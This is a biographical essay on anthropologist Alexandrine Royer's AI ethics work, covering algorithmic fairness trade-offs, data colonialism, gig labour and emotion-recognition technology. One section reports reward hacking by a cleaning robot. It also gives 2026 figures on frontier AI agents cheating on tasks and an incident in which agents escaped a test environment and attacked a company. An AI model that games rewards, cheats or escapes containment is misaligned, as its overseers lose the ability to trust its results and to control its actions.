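# Alexandrine Royer: an anthropologist's path through AI ethics

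## From McGill to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2019–2021

Alexandrine Royer is a social and economic anthropologist who works on technology, government and economic life, and a postdoctoral affiliate at the University of Cambridge. She holds a joint honours degree in history and anthropology from McGill University, and a master's degree and doctorate in social anthropology from Cambridge, according to her university profile, *Dr Alexandrine Royer*. None of these degrees is in computing. Between 2019 and 2021 she moved from student journalism and genocide education into AI ethics, bringing a historian's and anthropologist's curiosity about where data come from and who supplies them.

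Social anthropology is the comparative study of how people live, work, believe and organise themselves. Anthropologists once mostly studied small, distant communities, but today they may just as well study a laboratory or a bank. Comparison shows how local an arrangement can be. A salaried job with fixed hours, for example, seems normal in Montreal but rare in much of the world.

Anthropology's main method is ethnography, which involves observing and talking with people at length, usually where they live or work. This is slow, and Royer's later doctoral fieldwork among start-ups in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, took fifteen months. Ethnographers study fewer people than a large survey would, but they learn about them in more detail, including how what people do differs from what they report.

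AI ethics is the study of harms and duties in building and using AI, such as those concerning privacy, fairness and accountability. In Britain in 2020, for example, officials used an automated system to compute grades after the A-level school-leaving examinations were cancelled. Abhishek Gupta writes in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* that the system raised the scores of students from advantaged backgrounds and lowered those of disadvantaged students, and that the teachers' own grades replaced the computed ones after protests. Besides looking for the fault in the formula, as a computer scientist might, an anthropologist would want to know why officials trusted a formula with the decision.

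### Commentary on AI and on genocide, 2019–2020

Royer's published writing on AI goes back at least to June 2019, when the McGill International Review (MIR), an undergraduate journal of international affairs, ran her article *Is Canada Falling Behind When it Comes to Ethical AI?* The journal's archive dates it 6 June. MIR's author note, *Alexandrine Royer*, describes her as a recent graduate with a double major in history and anthropology (the Cambridge profile lists "Joint Honours") and an interest in digital culture and the intersection of technology and politics. Neither text gives the year of the degree.

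The article opens with the European Union's recently unveiled guidelines for the ethical regulation of AI by companies and governments, which Royer saw as part of an EU effort to become a global leader. She almost certainly meant the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released on 8 April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. According to *A Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a briefing by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the group was independent, had 52 members, and received comments from more than 500 contributors on a first draft released the previous December. In her title, Royer presents Canada as possibly lagging behind the EU. This focus on governments and their standing suits a journal of international affairs.

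On 1 July 2019 The Hill Times, a Canadian newspaper that covers politics and government, published *Selling the surveillance state*, an opinion piece about China's export of surveillance technology (Royer, 2019). Royer wrote that a society in which electronic eyes closely monitor every citizen's behaviour was no longer far-fetched, and she called on the international community to stop the spread of the technology before it eroded more civil liberties. She repeated the concern in one sentence of her guide for social scientists, *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), where she named Africa and Latin America as destinations for the technology.

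*Alexandrine Royer*, The Hill Times' author page, identifies her as a youth fellow at the Montreal Institute for Genocide and Human Rights Studies (MIGS). Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn founded MIGS in 1986, and an early project collected the unpublished diaries and memoirs of Holocaust survivors in Canada. It grew into a policy think tank at Concordia University, independent of the university's departments. *Montreal Institute for Genocide and Human Rights Studies*, an entry in EHRI's European portal for Holocaust research, describes its work as combining human rights, conflict prevention and emerging technologies. MIGS advises decision-makers on preventing mass atrocities and trains students and young professionals. It was a plausible way into technology policy for a history and anthropology graduate interested in surveillance.

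Her second piece for The Hill Times appeared on 7 April 2020, the International Day of Reflection on the Rwandan genocide, in which more than 800,000 people were killed in 100 days. Royer warned that the global community risked forgetting the victims. The coronavirus pandemic was then a few weeks old in Canada, and the newspaper illustrated the piece with a photograph of the foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, who had been occupied with consular and diplomatic work. This time the newspaper identified her as a member of the Foundation for Genocide Education, without stating her role there. The published summary does not mention technology, but the piece is relevant to her path because Rwanda later became the site of her doctorate.

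In her University of Cambridge profile, Royer doesn't mention the foundation. She writes that her research began at MIGS and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where she "held research roles exploring the ethics of artificial intelligence". Since the phrase covers both places, by her account she was already working on AI at MIGS, the genocide-studies institute. The subject of the July 2019 article makes this plausible.

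### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute and Royer's post

Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit, in 2018. On its *About* page, the institute describes its purpose as "democratizing AI ethics literacy", that is, giving citizens, policymakers and business leaders enough knowledge to judge what AI does to society. Its work has no paywall. Gupta died in 2024.

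Much of the institute's work in 2020 was reading, summarising and commenting. When the European Commission published a white paper on AI, a document setting out policy options, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) sent a response combining its staff's analysis with contributions from workshops it had held on 27 May and 3 June. That month it also published *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the first in a series of roughly quarterly digests. Gupta addressed the report to researchers and practitioners who had to weigh the social effects of AI for their organisations, and it covered topics including disinformation, security and jobs. The institute also publishes a newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, which was weekly at the start of 2021 and now goes to more than 15,000 subscribers every two weeks. Its teaching now includes a learning community that takes cohorts of participants through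 AI ethics topics.

Royer was at MAIEI by 29 August 2020, when it published her guide for social scientists and introduced her as "our Educational Program Manager". *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* lists her in a team of fifteen, and the next two reports, in January and April 2021, again give her the managerial title. So does the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that published her article on digital labour. These sources do not show when she took up the post or left it, and the Cambridge profile gives no dates for it either.

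A programme manager and someone in a "research role" may differ less than the words suggest. MAIEI called itself a research institute until October 2020, but by January 2021 its one-line description of itself was an organisation for AI ethics literacy. Its staff did research largely by explaining other people's research. The January report describes the duties of Marianna Ganapini, the faculty director, who managed curriculum development and public consultations, but not Royer's. The work that survives under Royer's name is writing, which fits either label.

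### Seven summaries

Royer wrote seven of the 28 research paper summaries in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's January 2021 report, more than any other contributor. They cover benchmark datasets, gig work in Africa, older adults and fake news, the political power of social media platforms, women's and men's views of facial recognition at work, an AI system in a hospital setting, and a project to document machine translation research on African languages. The institute told readers that its summaries mix the original material with staff insights, so they are imperfect evidence of Royer's own views, though she offers judgments in the last paragraph of several.

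The summary closest to her training concerns a paper by Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and colleagues on benchmark datasets, the standard collections of examples researchers use to test and compare machine learning models. Data scientists had mostly responded to complaints about bias by adjusting their systems' outputs or evening out the representation of different groups in the training data. Denton and colleagues object that both remedies leave unexamined why somebody gathered the data, under what conditions, and with whose unacknowledged labour. They describe how these questions get lost as a dataset spreads. A university group releases it, other researchers adopt it as a benchmark, and with use it comes to look like a natural object. Companies then build commercial tools on it and treat the move from the laboratory to the market as only a change of scale.

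As a remedy, Denton and colleagues want researchers to write a dataset's "genealogy", a term they borrow from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. This means tracing how the dataset's makers justified their choices, what circumstances produced it, how it gained its authority, and what routines now govern the collecting and labelling of data. Their example of a buried history is that of Henrietta Lacks, a Black American woman whose cancer cells were taken without her consent. Royer calls the questions a good start. She adds that the history of science is full of data-gathering that preyed on minorities with little power to object, and that there is no reason to treat data science as an exception. That precedent is a reason to look into a dataset's past, but the case against any particular dataset would still need the archival work that Denton and colleagues call for.

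Royer also summarised a study of online freelance work by Mohammad Amir Anwar and Mark Graham. Over four years they studied 65 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda who found work through Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers for online tasks. Politicians and development organisations had promoted such work as a way out of unemployment that also gave workers freedom and flexibility. Several workers said it paid better than local jobs, but the extra money went into faster internet connections. A first contract was hard to win. Clients could end a job without warning or refuse to pay for work they judged unsatisfactory, and the platform took screenshots of workers' laptops to check that they were working. Only those from wealthier and better-educated backgrounds could really choose their hours. Many of the rest were tired, lonely and anxious about income.

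Anthropology's habit of comparing societies is useful here. The economist Guy Standing had described the emergence of a new working class, the "precariat", that falls through the gaps in social security. Anwar and Graham point out that the idea fits Africa poorly, because many people there had never had a standard employment contract to lose, and for some, platform work was a step towards regular employment. Royer fairly reports this point, which makes it harder to call the work simply exploitative. She still concludes firmly that the platforms, which have their headquarters in North America, will not guarantee fair conditions unless governments make them, and she asks policymakers at every level to act on labour standards before a "global digital underclass" forms. A regulator can learn from interviews with 65 people on one platform what the work is like for them, but would need other evidence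 to know how many workers are in the same position, or how many would lose the income if rules made them more expensive to hire.

Two further summaries deal with misinformation, and both avoid putting the blame on the individual user. Nadia Brashier and Daniel Schacter reviewed psychological research on older adults, who share a disproportionate amount of fake news. Failing memory explains part of this, because a false claim seen many times feels familiar and an older reader may forget that a fact-checker rejected it. Yet in one study of headlines after the 2016 American election, older adults were better than younger ones at telling true from false at first sight. Brashier and Schacter therefore also consider social circumstances. People's social circles shrink with age while their trust in those who remain grows. Many older users were also new to social media, as the share of Americans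 over 65 using it rose from 8% to 40% in less than a decade. Royer concludes that countermeasures should suit older users' motives and social circles, since fact-check labels alone do not reliably change beliefs.

The legal scholar Natali Helberger sees the platforms themselves as the problem. She uses the term *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, which comes from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and means the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form their opinions. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had brought in laws that fine platforms for failing to police content. Helberger thinks such laws make the problem worse because they confirm the companies as governors of public speech. She would rather disperse the companies' power, for instance through laws on media concentration, though these would need new ways of measuring audience reach and ownership before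 they could apply to a social network. Royer welcomes the concept of opinion power. In her summary, she also compares the propaganda of twentieth-century Germany with the use of Facebook during the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. She does not attribute the comparison to Helberger, and it may reflect her own earlier fellowship at a genocide-studies institute. She had also used the Myanmar case in her 2020 guide.

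In Royer's 2019 commentary, the danger came from a state that sold surveillance equipment. By January 2021, in the work she chose or was given to summarise, companies held most of the power and governments were the bodies that should restrain them. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, had pointed out in her foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's October report that MAIEI's digests, like most work in AI ethics, looked mainly at the West. Royer's January summaries partly addressed this weakness, since two of the seven were about Africa.

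She contributed six more summaries to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, published in April 2021, including ones on the limits of global inclusion in AI development, the carbon footprint of computing, and privacy after death. Another covered a paper by Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey on the ethics of emotion in AI systems, a subject she had studied in her master's research at Cambridge. In the report's opening essay, the historian Edward Higgs remarked that anthropologists, sociologists and ethicists contributed to the institute's briefings, but historians were mostly absent. Royer, who had a degree in both history and anthropology, was a partial exception.

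## The 2020 guide to AI ethics for social scientists

Royer had set out her views on AI more fully in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*, which MAIEI published in August 2020 and which appeared on the open research archive arXiv that October. She wrote it for social scientists who found AI's jargon unfamiliar and its pace hard to follow. The first half surveys the harms that algorithms had caused and the fixes that computer scientists proposed, and the second half covers what anthropologists could add. Royer reports no fieldwork of her own, and the guide's 157 notes refer to other people's books, studies and journalism.

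An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn data into a result. Most algorithms in the guide are part of machine learning systems, in which the computer works out the steps from past examples. One such system was a recruiting tool that Amazon later scrapped. Its engineers trained it on old CVs from a male-dominated industry, and it became biased towards male candidates. Royer stresses that the engineers had not set out to exclude women. She thinks such failures often happen despite good intentions, so she looks for their causes in how people gather data and build systems.

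### Fairness by design

One response is to write the missing values into the code. Royer relies here on *The Ethical Algorithm*, by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. Engineers can protect privacy with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results computed from a database so that nobody can tell whether it included a particular person's record. For fairness, they can require a system to treat groups of people equally by some numerical measure. Kearns and Roth also want designers to plan for self-interested users. A navigation app that gives each driver the quickest route can make congestion worse, so they would have it minimise everyone's total driving time, even though some drivers would sometimes have to take a slower route.

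Royer thinks these tools are useful but don't settle the hardest decision. Her example is a lender with applicants from two groups, A and B. One definition of fairness, statistical parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Royer points out that this can lead the lender to refuse people who would have repaid and lend to people who will default. She gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

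Suppose that 100 people apply from each group, that 60 in A and 40 in B would repay, and that the lender can predict perfectly who they are and has enough money for 100 loans. If it cares only about repayment, it makes 60 loans in A and 40 in B and gets all its money back. Statistical parity requires 50 in each, so the lender refuses ten people in A who would have repaid and funds ten in B who will default. Better prediction cannot resolve this conflict, because it comes from the two groups' different repayment rates.

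| Loans to A | Loans to B | Gap between groups | Repayers refused in A | Defaulters funded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each loan that the lender moves from A to B narrows the gap by two and adds two mistakes. No split in the table beats another on both counts, so the splits form a Pareto frontier, where improving one aim means worsening the other. Royer argues that society should choose the point on it. Data scientists, she says, are often reluctant to give up accuracy, so if the choice were left to them, they would probably pick a split near 60 and 40.

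Under another definition, a lender is fair if it refuses good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. With perfect prediction, the 60–40 split meets this definition because the lender refuses no good borrowers, but it still fails statistical parity. If the predictions are imperfect and the lender wrongly refuses a quarter of those who would repay in each group, 15 people in A and 10 in B, the rates are still equal, but 25 people have lost loans they would have repaid. As Royer puts it, the result may be fair to the collective but not to the individual.

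She also asks where differences between groups come from. In her college admissions example, A is the wealthier group and can afford better preparation, while students from B might do just as well once admitted. A model that learns mainly from A's records will base its threshold on them and may reject those students from B. Choosing which groups to compare also takes judgment. A lender could approve women as often as men, and Black applicants as often as white ones, and still turn down most Black women. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering.

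Royer adds that values differ between countries. European law protects personal data more strictly than North American law does, and she describes China and Russia as combining strict consumer privacy rules with heavy government surveillance. A trade-off that suits one society may therefore be unacceptable in another.

### Who should choose

Royer does not trust technology companies to make these choices alone. Facebook makes its money by selling advertisers access to its users, and technology companies lobby against privacy laws. Men held about 80% of the engineering jobs at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. In a survey by the software firm Anaconda, only 18% of data science students were learning about ethics. Royer thinks the companies lack transparency and awareness and belong to an economic system that puts profit above social aims, but she avoids calling them bad. She wants lawmakers,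 ethicists, community organisations and the wider public to decide what the algorithms should do.

This is a good case against leaving the decision to the companies, but it helps less in making the decision, because Royer doesn't say how the other parties would agree. In the lending example, a legislature might want 50 loans in each group while good borrowers in A insisted on 60. Shared principles would not resolve the dispute, because both sides could appeal to fairness, one of eight themes on which a Harvard review cited by Royer found agreement across 36 documents on AI principles. She sensibly treats such principles as starting points that people still have to work out in law and everyday practice.

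### Whose assumptions a system carries

Royer thinks ethnography can help a society find out which values a system already contains, which it has to know before it can change them. Her earliest example is the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's work on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. The "knowledge engineers" who built them had to collect the specialist's knowledge and put it into a form a computer could use. Forsythe observed these engineers at work and found that the knowledge they built in reflected their own interests and perspectives. In 1993, many of them were white, middle-class Western men. She warned that other people would find it harder to make themselves heard as the world came to rely on such machines.

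Forsythe also made the ethnographer's usual point that what people say they do may not match what they do. A designer who builds an expert system only from interviews with a doctor, for example, may program the doctor's description of making a diagnosis and miss how the doctor actually makes one.

Nick Seaver, another anthropologist, studied a music recommendation company he calls Whisper. Brad, an engineer, tuned a playlist generator by listening to it. When the results sounded good to him, he asked a teammate to listen, and then the rest of the team and their product manager. The new settings then went to the whole company and to small groups of users. If those users listened less, the manager could undo the change. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person checks or approves what a machine does. Seaver advises anyone who cannot see one to look for a bigger loop, and Royer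 bases her case for social scientists' role in monitoring AI on this advice.

Seaver also warned anthropologists that if they cast themselves as defenders of the human against the machine, they will overlook the people working inside the system. Royer does not always heed this warning. She writes that impersonal numbers are replacing mutual aid and community standards, and she ends by recommending anthropology as a reminder of what it means to be human.

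For *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) led a review of more than 800 articles and books on five regions of the world. They were as interested in the places where people use systems as in the people who build them, whom Forsythe and Seaver studied. Alexa Hagerty later led a project on emotion-reading machines that Royer worked on. She and Igor Rubinov call AI a "technosocial system" because its technical and social sides cannot be separated. Most families in Japan, for instance, are unwilling to have robots care for elderly relatives, even though the country is known for its affection for robots.

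Hagerty and Rubinov also warn against explaining everything by culture. They describe a doctor in California who wondered which beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. An anthropologist found that the father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work.

Royer repeats the Japanese example, the warning about culture and the call for more ethnography, but states the main finding more firmly than Hagerty and Rubinov do. They write that AI is likely to have markedly different effects in different places, and Royer paraphrases this as a claim that it already does. They had reason to be cautious, because they found little systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere and so drew on studies of similar technologies, such as mobile phones and CCTV.

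### Algorithmic colonialism and the ownership of data

Royer also looks at who gains and who decides in relations between countries. She takes the term "algorithmic colonialism" from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury. The term compares foreign companies that extract data and profit from poorer countries with the colonial powers that extracted raw materials. In one of her cases, Zimbabwe's government agreed, without consulting the public, to send data on millions of faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese company that wanted to train its systems on darker skin. In another, lending apps gave poor Kenyans quick loans and left many in perpetual debt. Relatives and acquaintances had once lent on trust and could renegotiate terms, but the apps replaced their judgment with a credit score.

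The comparison is strongest in the Zimbabwean case, where people had no say in how their faces were used. Kenyan borrowers, however, chose the apps, and the Kenyan state owned 35% of Safaricom, the telecommunications company that Royer discusses. Following the researcher Abeba Birhane, she replies that Britain's Vodafone held 40% and foreign investors the remaining 25%, which meant that much of the wealth left the country. That supports her point about profit but leaves open whether borrowers would have been better off without the apps. Royer also concludes that AI is "part of the norm" in global inequality. A list of harmful cases is not enough to establish this, because it leaves out the projects that did no harm.

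Being left out of data can also harm people. Google's maps showed only 26 of Rio de Janeiro's roughly 1,000 favelas, poor neighbourhoods where about a quarter of the city's people live. Royer links such gaps to a lack of services like mail delivery and rubbish collection. Undocumented migrants in the United States, however, may stay out of databases on purpose. Because more data would help some people but expose others, Royer asks who controls the data. Indigenous groups have claimed "data sovereignty", which includes the right to govern how others collect and use data about them. One reason appears in Maggie Walter's research in Australia, where official statistics describe Indigenous people mainly by their disadvantages and few Indigenous-owned data exist to balance the picture.

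### Labour and medicine

Royer doubts that automation simply removes human work. Some of it becomes ghost work, paid labour hidden behind services that seem automatic. She draws on Benjamin Shestakofsky's ethnography of AllDone, a start-up that ran an online marketplace. When its engineers lacked the resources to automate a task, a contract team in the Philippines did it by hand. Many sellers could not understand the site's rules, so the company hired telephone agents to explain them patiently and keep the sellers from leaving. AllDone's software therefore created jobs, although Royer emphasises that the Filipino contractors were badly paid and on short-term contracts.

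Her best evidence for ethnography comes from medicine. Designers had built a free-standing kiosk for patients with urinary tract infections, to shorten the wait at urgent-care clinics. It was efficient in trials and patients liked it, but it failed in hospital emergency departments. Fewer patients than expected were eligible, and staff resisted it. Nurses found the kiosk a time-consuming detour and feared that sending someone to it would reveal the diagnosis to everyone nearby. Researchers who watched the department at work could see these problems, which a test of the kiosk alone would have missed.

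The kiosk's failure was fairly harmless. Royer's more serious example is fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that doctors diagnose largely from what patients tell them. Computer scientists were trying to diagnose it from patterns of neural activity. She warns that if their system became the standard, patients who did not fit its patterns could lose treatment they had qualified for.

### Reward hacking and "wicked autonomy"

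The guide only briefly covers AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing accidents or escaping human control. Royer cites Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make more mess to clean. Rewarding something that normally tracks cleaning, such as bleach use, can also fail, because the robot could waste the bleach. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

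Royer quotes Kearns and Roth, who feared algorithms "altering what it means to be human" more than algorithms becoming more powerful than people. She also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who called the machine learning of the time "really stupid". Borrowing a phrase from Seaver, she writes that algorithms have "no wicked autonomy". When algorithms go wrong, she wants people to examine the technical teams, their leaders and how they identify problems.

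Most of the systems she had in mind ranked, sorted or recommended things. By 2026 companies were also relying on AI agents, which carried out multi-step tasks by themselves and sometimes cheated. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%, according to East Money's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The report also describes an incident from July, when OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

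If "no wicked autonomy" means that a system does only what somebody decided it should do, these cases count against it. Royer could reply that people still chose how to train the agents, what to give them access to and when to release them. The figures partly support this. Three Google DeepMind models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested tried to cheat at times. The researchers found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and they think that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

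Developers can apparently make cheating rarer, but they have not eliminated it, and they remain responsible for what they release. Seaver accepted that algorithms can produce results nobody anticipated, but he coined his phrase for software that people constantly adjust, such as news filters and music recommenders. The phrase applies less well to an agent that acts for long stretches without a human check. Royer's advice to look at the team also has limits, since a more diverse group of engineers could have written the same faulty reward for the cleaning robot. Ethnographers could still find out why a company releases a model that often cheats, which nobody can learn from a benchmark.

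### Two accounts of social credit

Because Royer relies on other people's work, she sometimes repeats their disagreements. The clearest case is China's social credit system, a group of official schemes that record the conduct of people and organisations and blacklist some of them. In her opening survey of harms, Royer describes a "social ranking system that can subtract citizen rights" alongside the facial recognition that China uses to monitor its Uighur minority. Much later, she criticises Western media for making claims about social credit without evidence. She writes that its measures mainly target fraud and corruption in local government, and that the United States also has blacklists and mass surveillance. She cites an article in *The Diplomat*, a current affairs magazine.

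Both accounts could be partly true, since a scheme against fraud can also take away people's rights. But Royer does not connect them, so a newcomer cannot tell whether the first is an example of the reporting that the second condemns. The first account warns about authoritarian governments, as her 2019 article on surveillance exports did. The second is part of a plea for cooperation between China and the West, in which she argues that misunderstandings often do more damage than real differences. She says, for example, that commentators misread China's stated goal of leadership in AI as a claim to dominance. Long fieldwork in a Chinese town, of the kind she recommends elsewhere in the guide, would be one way to learn how social credit affects the people on its lists.

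## Research on machines that read emotions, 2020–2021

In 2020, Royer was researching affective computing, technology that detects, interprets or simulates human emotion, for an MPhil (a master's degree) at Cambridge. The field began in the 1990s, and the computer scientist Rosalind Picard outlined it in her 1997 book *Affective Computing*. By the time of Royer's research, companies were selling the technology in phone apps, wristbands and headbands.

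### From a face to a label

An affective computing product uses a sensor, such as a camera, microphone or wristband, to record a person's face, voice or pulse. A model then labels the recording, for example as "angry" or "calm", and the product acts on that label. PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?* describes the software made by Affectiva, a company that Rana el Kaliouby co-founded. The software finds landmarks on the face, analyses the pixels around them and classifies the expression. It then maps combinations of expressions to one of seven emotions, or to a state such as drowsiness. Market researchers have used the results to test advertisements, and the software also runs in furry robots meant to keep children interested in learning.

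*The wellness industry's risky embrace of AI-driven mental health care*, an article Royer wrote for Brookings as a doctoral candidate, describes wearable devices meant to read emotions. A wristband from Sentio Solutions measured sweat, skin temperature and blood flow, while an app asked the wearer to pick a label such as "distressed" or "content". The Apollo Neuro ankle band monitored variation in the wearer's heart rate and vibrated to relieve stress. Royer points out that excitement, fear or coffee can all make the heart race.

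Faces are ambiguous too. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on how people express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal across cultures and situations, and even among people in the same situation. An angry person may not scowl, and someone who scowls may be confused or concentrating instead. Researchers had also not studied enough cultures and contexts to know how far their findings generalise.

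"More often than chance" is a low standard. Suppose a camera samples 1,000 moments in an office, and the worker on screen is angry in 50 of them. Workers scowl in 30 of the 50 angry moments, and in 95 of the other 950 because they are concentrating. A scowl is then six times as likely when a worker is angry, but software that labelled every scowl "angry" would be right 30 times and wrong 95 times, and it would miss the other 20 angry moments.

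*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) later gave the critics more support. Researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 categories of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with at least moderate reliability and specificity.

Developers answer with a social argument and larger datasets. In *Computers can now read your emotions*, el Kaliouby (2017) starts from the importance of emotional intelligence among people and presents her technology as a way to give computers some of it. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, she adds that young people are losing some ability to empathise because they grow up with digital interfaces that leave emotion out. She wants people to opt in before anyone shares their data, and believes the potential for good "far outweighs the bad".

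*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) uses a much larger dataset than most, with 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. Software measured 36 kinds of movement, mostly of the facial muscles, in one frame per second and averaged each measurement over the video. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but a product has to label one person's feelings correctly at one moment, which a pattern across thousands of videos does not guarantee.

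The two camps disagree less than the marketing suggests. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Alan Cowen and colleagues, whose article accompanied the 2019 review, argued that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together. They also accepted that expression varies with culture and situation. On either view, software that reads six or seven emotions from a face alone lacks much of the information it would need.

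### What counts as working

Describing her MPhil dissertation in her University of Cambridge profile, Royer writes that affective computing scientists judged their technologies both by how well the tools read emotions and by whether they prompted users to regulate their own emotions. She does not say there how many scientists she studied, or whether she observed them at work or relied on interviews and publications, so it is hard to tell how widely the finding applies.

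A device can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. For example, a researcher could test the accuracy of a wristband that vibrates when it detects stress by comparing its readings with an independent measure of the wearer's stress. To test whether the band prompts self-regulation, the researcher would check whether the wearer slowed down and became calmer after it vibrated. A band that vibrated at random could fail the first test and pass the second, since any reminder to breathe slowly may help. A trial could separate the effect of detecting stress from the effect of the reminder itself by giving some wearers a band that responds to their pulse and others one that vibrates at random.

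Royer's finding therefore limits what the scientific objection can achieve. Evidence that a scowl is a poor sign of anger is a stronger objection to a company that claims to detect anger than to one that promises only to calm customers. The promise to calm customers raises the separate question of who decides which feelings need regulating and for what purpose. Royer's answer is that the tools discipline bodily sensations "in the service of performance optimisation". As an example of the commercial interest, her Brookings article reports that companies were offering their employees digital mental health tools, and that the consultancy McKinsey had concluded such tools could reduce the productivity lost to burnout.

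An earlier University of Cambridge profile describes the dissertation as a study of how affective devices act as "technologies of enchantment and of the self". The anthropologist Alfred Gell used "enchantment" to explain how technically brilliant objects captivate people who cannot see how they were made. Foucault used "technologies of the self" for the practices by which people work on their own bodies, thoughts and conduct. A stress band fits both ideas, because its wearer may trust a reading she cannot check, and may change her behaviour to improve it.

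Royer also argues that the ideals of self-improvement in affective computing are particular to the political and economic order that emerged after the 1990s. Self-improvement is much older than that (Samuel Smiles published *Self-Help* in 1859), but continuous measurement seems newer. In the Brookings article, Royer describes people whose devices already nudge them about sleep, exercise and food, and calls tracking emotions a natural next step. She worries that this shifts responsibility for mental health from healthcare providers to users. Her account of how the products fit their time is plausible, but the timing alone cannot show that economic change shaped their design.

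### The emotion economy

Royer writes in her profile that she coined the term "emotion economy" during her MPhil to describe the sale of bodily data that affective computing tools read as emotions. Others had used the phrase at least three years earlier. On 24 February 2017, Affectiva's blog published a guest post by the futurist Yonck (2017), *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, which linked the phrase to an article that already had it in its title. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, lead author of the 2019 review, also used the phrase in 2017. *Emotion economy*, an endnote to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, gives examples of this new economy that include Microsoft's and Google's image-reading services.

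Royer may have arrived at the phrase independently. Yonck meant a growing market of devices, software and services, which he expected to bring tremendous changes, many of them beneficial. Royer's own definition is more critical. She puts "emotions" in quotation marks, which leaves open whether what is sold is emotion at all or only a pulse that somebody has labelled as emotion.

In her Brookings article, Royer feared that people who could not afford a therapist would have to make do with automated care of uncertain quality. A chatbot could be free to download, while a Muse headband, which gives feedback on brain activity during meditation, cost $250 and the Apollo Neuro band $349. One study she cites found that only 2.08% of psychosocial and wellness apps had published, peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and in another, 74% of participants stopped using their depression apps. But she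 also reports that nearly half of the 60 million Americans with mental health conditions had no access to treatment. For them the alternative to an app is no treatment, so a weak app might still help. Her case is stronger where an app could do harm, as when reviewers of 69 depression apps found six that gave inaccurate information about suicide hotlines.

Royer does credit the field with advances in detecting strokes from the face and Parkinson's disease from speech. Doctors can check those results against a diagnosis, but emotion labels such as "content" or "distressed" are much harder to verify.

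### Training children to show feelings

On 8 April 2021 Royer was due to contribute to a roundtable on psychological anthropology and data-driven technology. Her subject was emotion recognition in behavioural training for schoolchildren and people on the autism spectrum. In the abstract for *Making humans into machines* (2021), she argues that such systems rely on a "highly reductive" model of emotion from Western psychology because developers need something simple enough to use at scale.

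She warns that the systems could treat any emotional difference as a departure from Western norms and increase the stigma attached to autism. A training program needs a target, such as a smile for happiness, and has to mark some responses as wrong. A child who is happy without smiling would then learn that her expression is wrong, and her teacher might come to think so too.

Royer calls the work exploratory and writes that it "seeks to examine" these systems. The abstract reports no participants or results, so the stigma is a risk she proposes to investigate. Testing for stigma would mean following autistic children through a program and asking them, their classmates and their teachers how they saw one another before and after.

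El Kaliouby's research began with autism when she was a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning*. A tool that helps autistic people understand a colleague's expression could make daily life easier for those who want the help. But Barrett and colleagues note that treatment plans often teach autistic people to recognise standard facial expressions, and that this training does not carry over well to real-world skills. This may be partly because real faces seldom match the standard ones.

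### JUST AI and virtual reality

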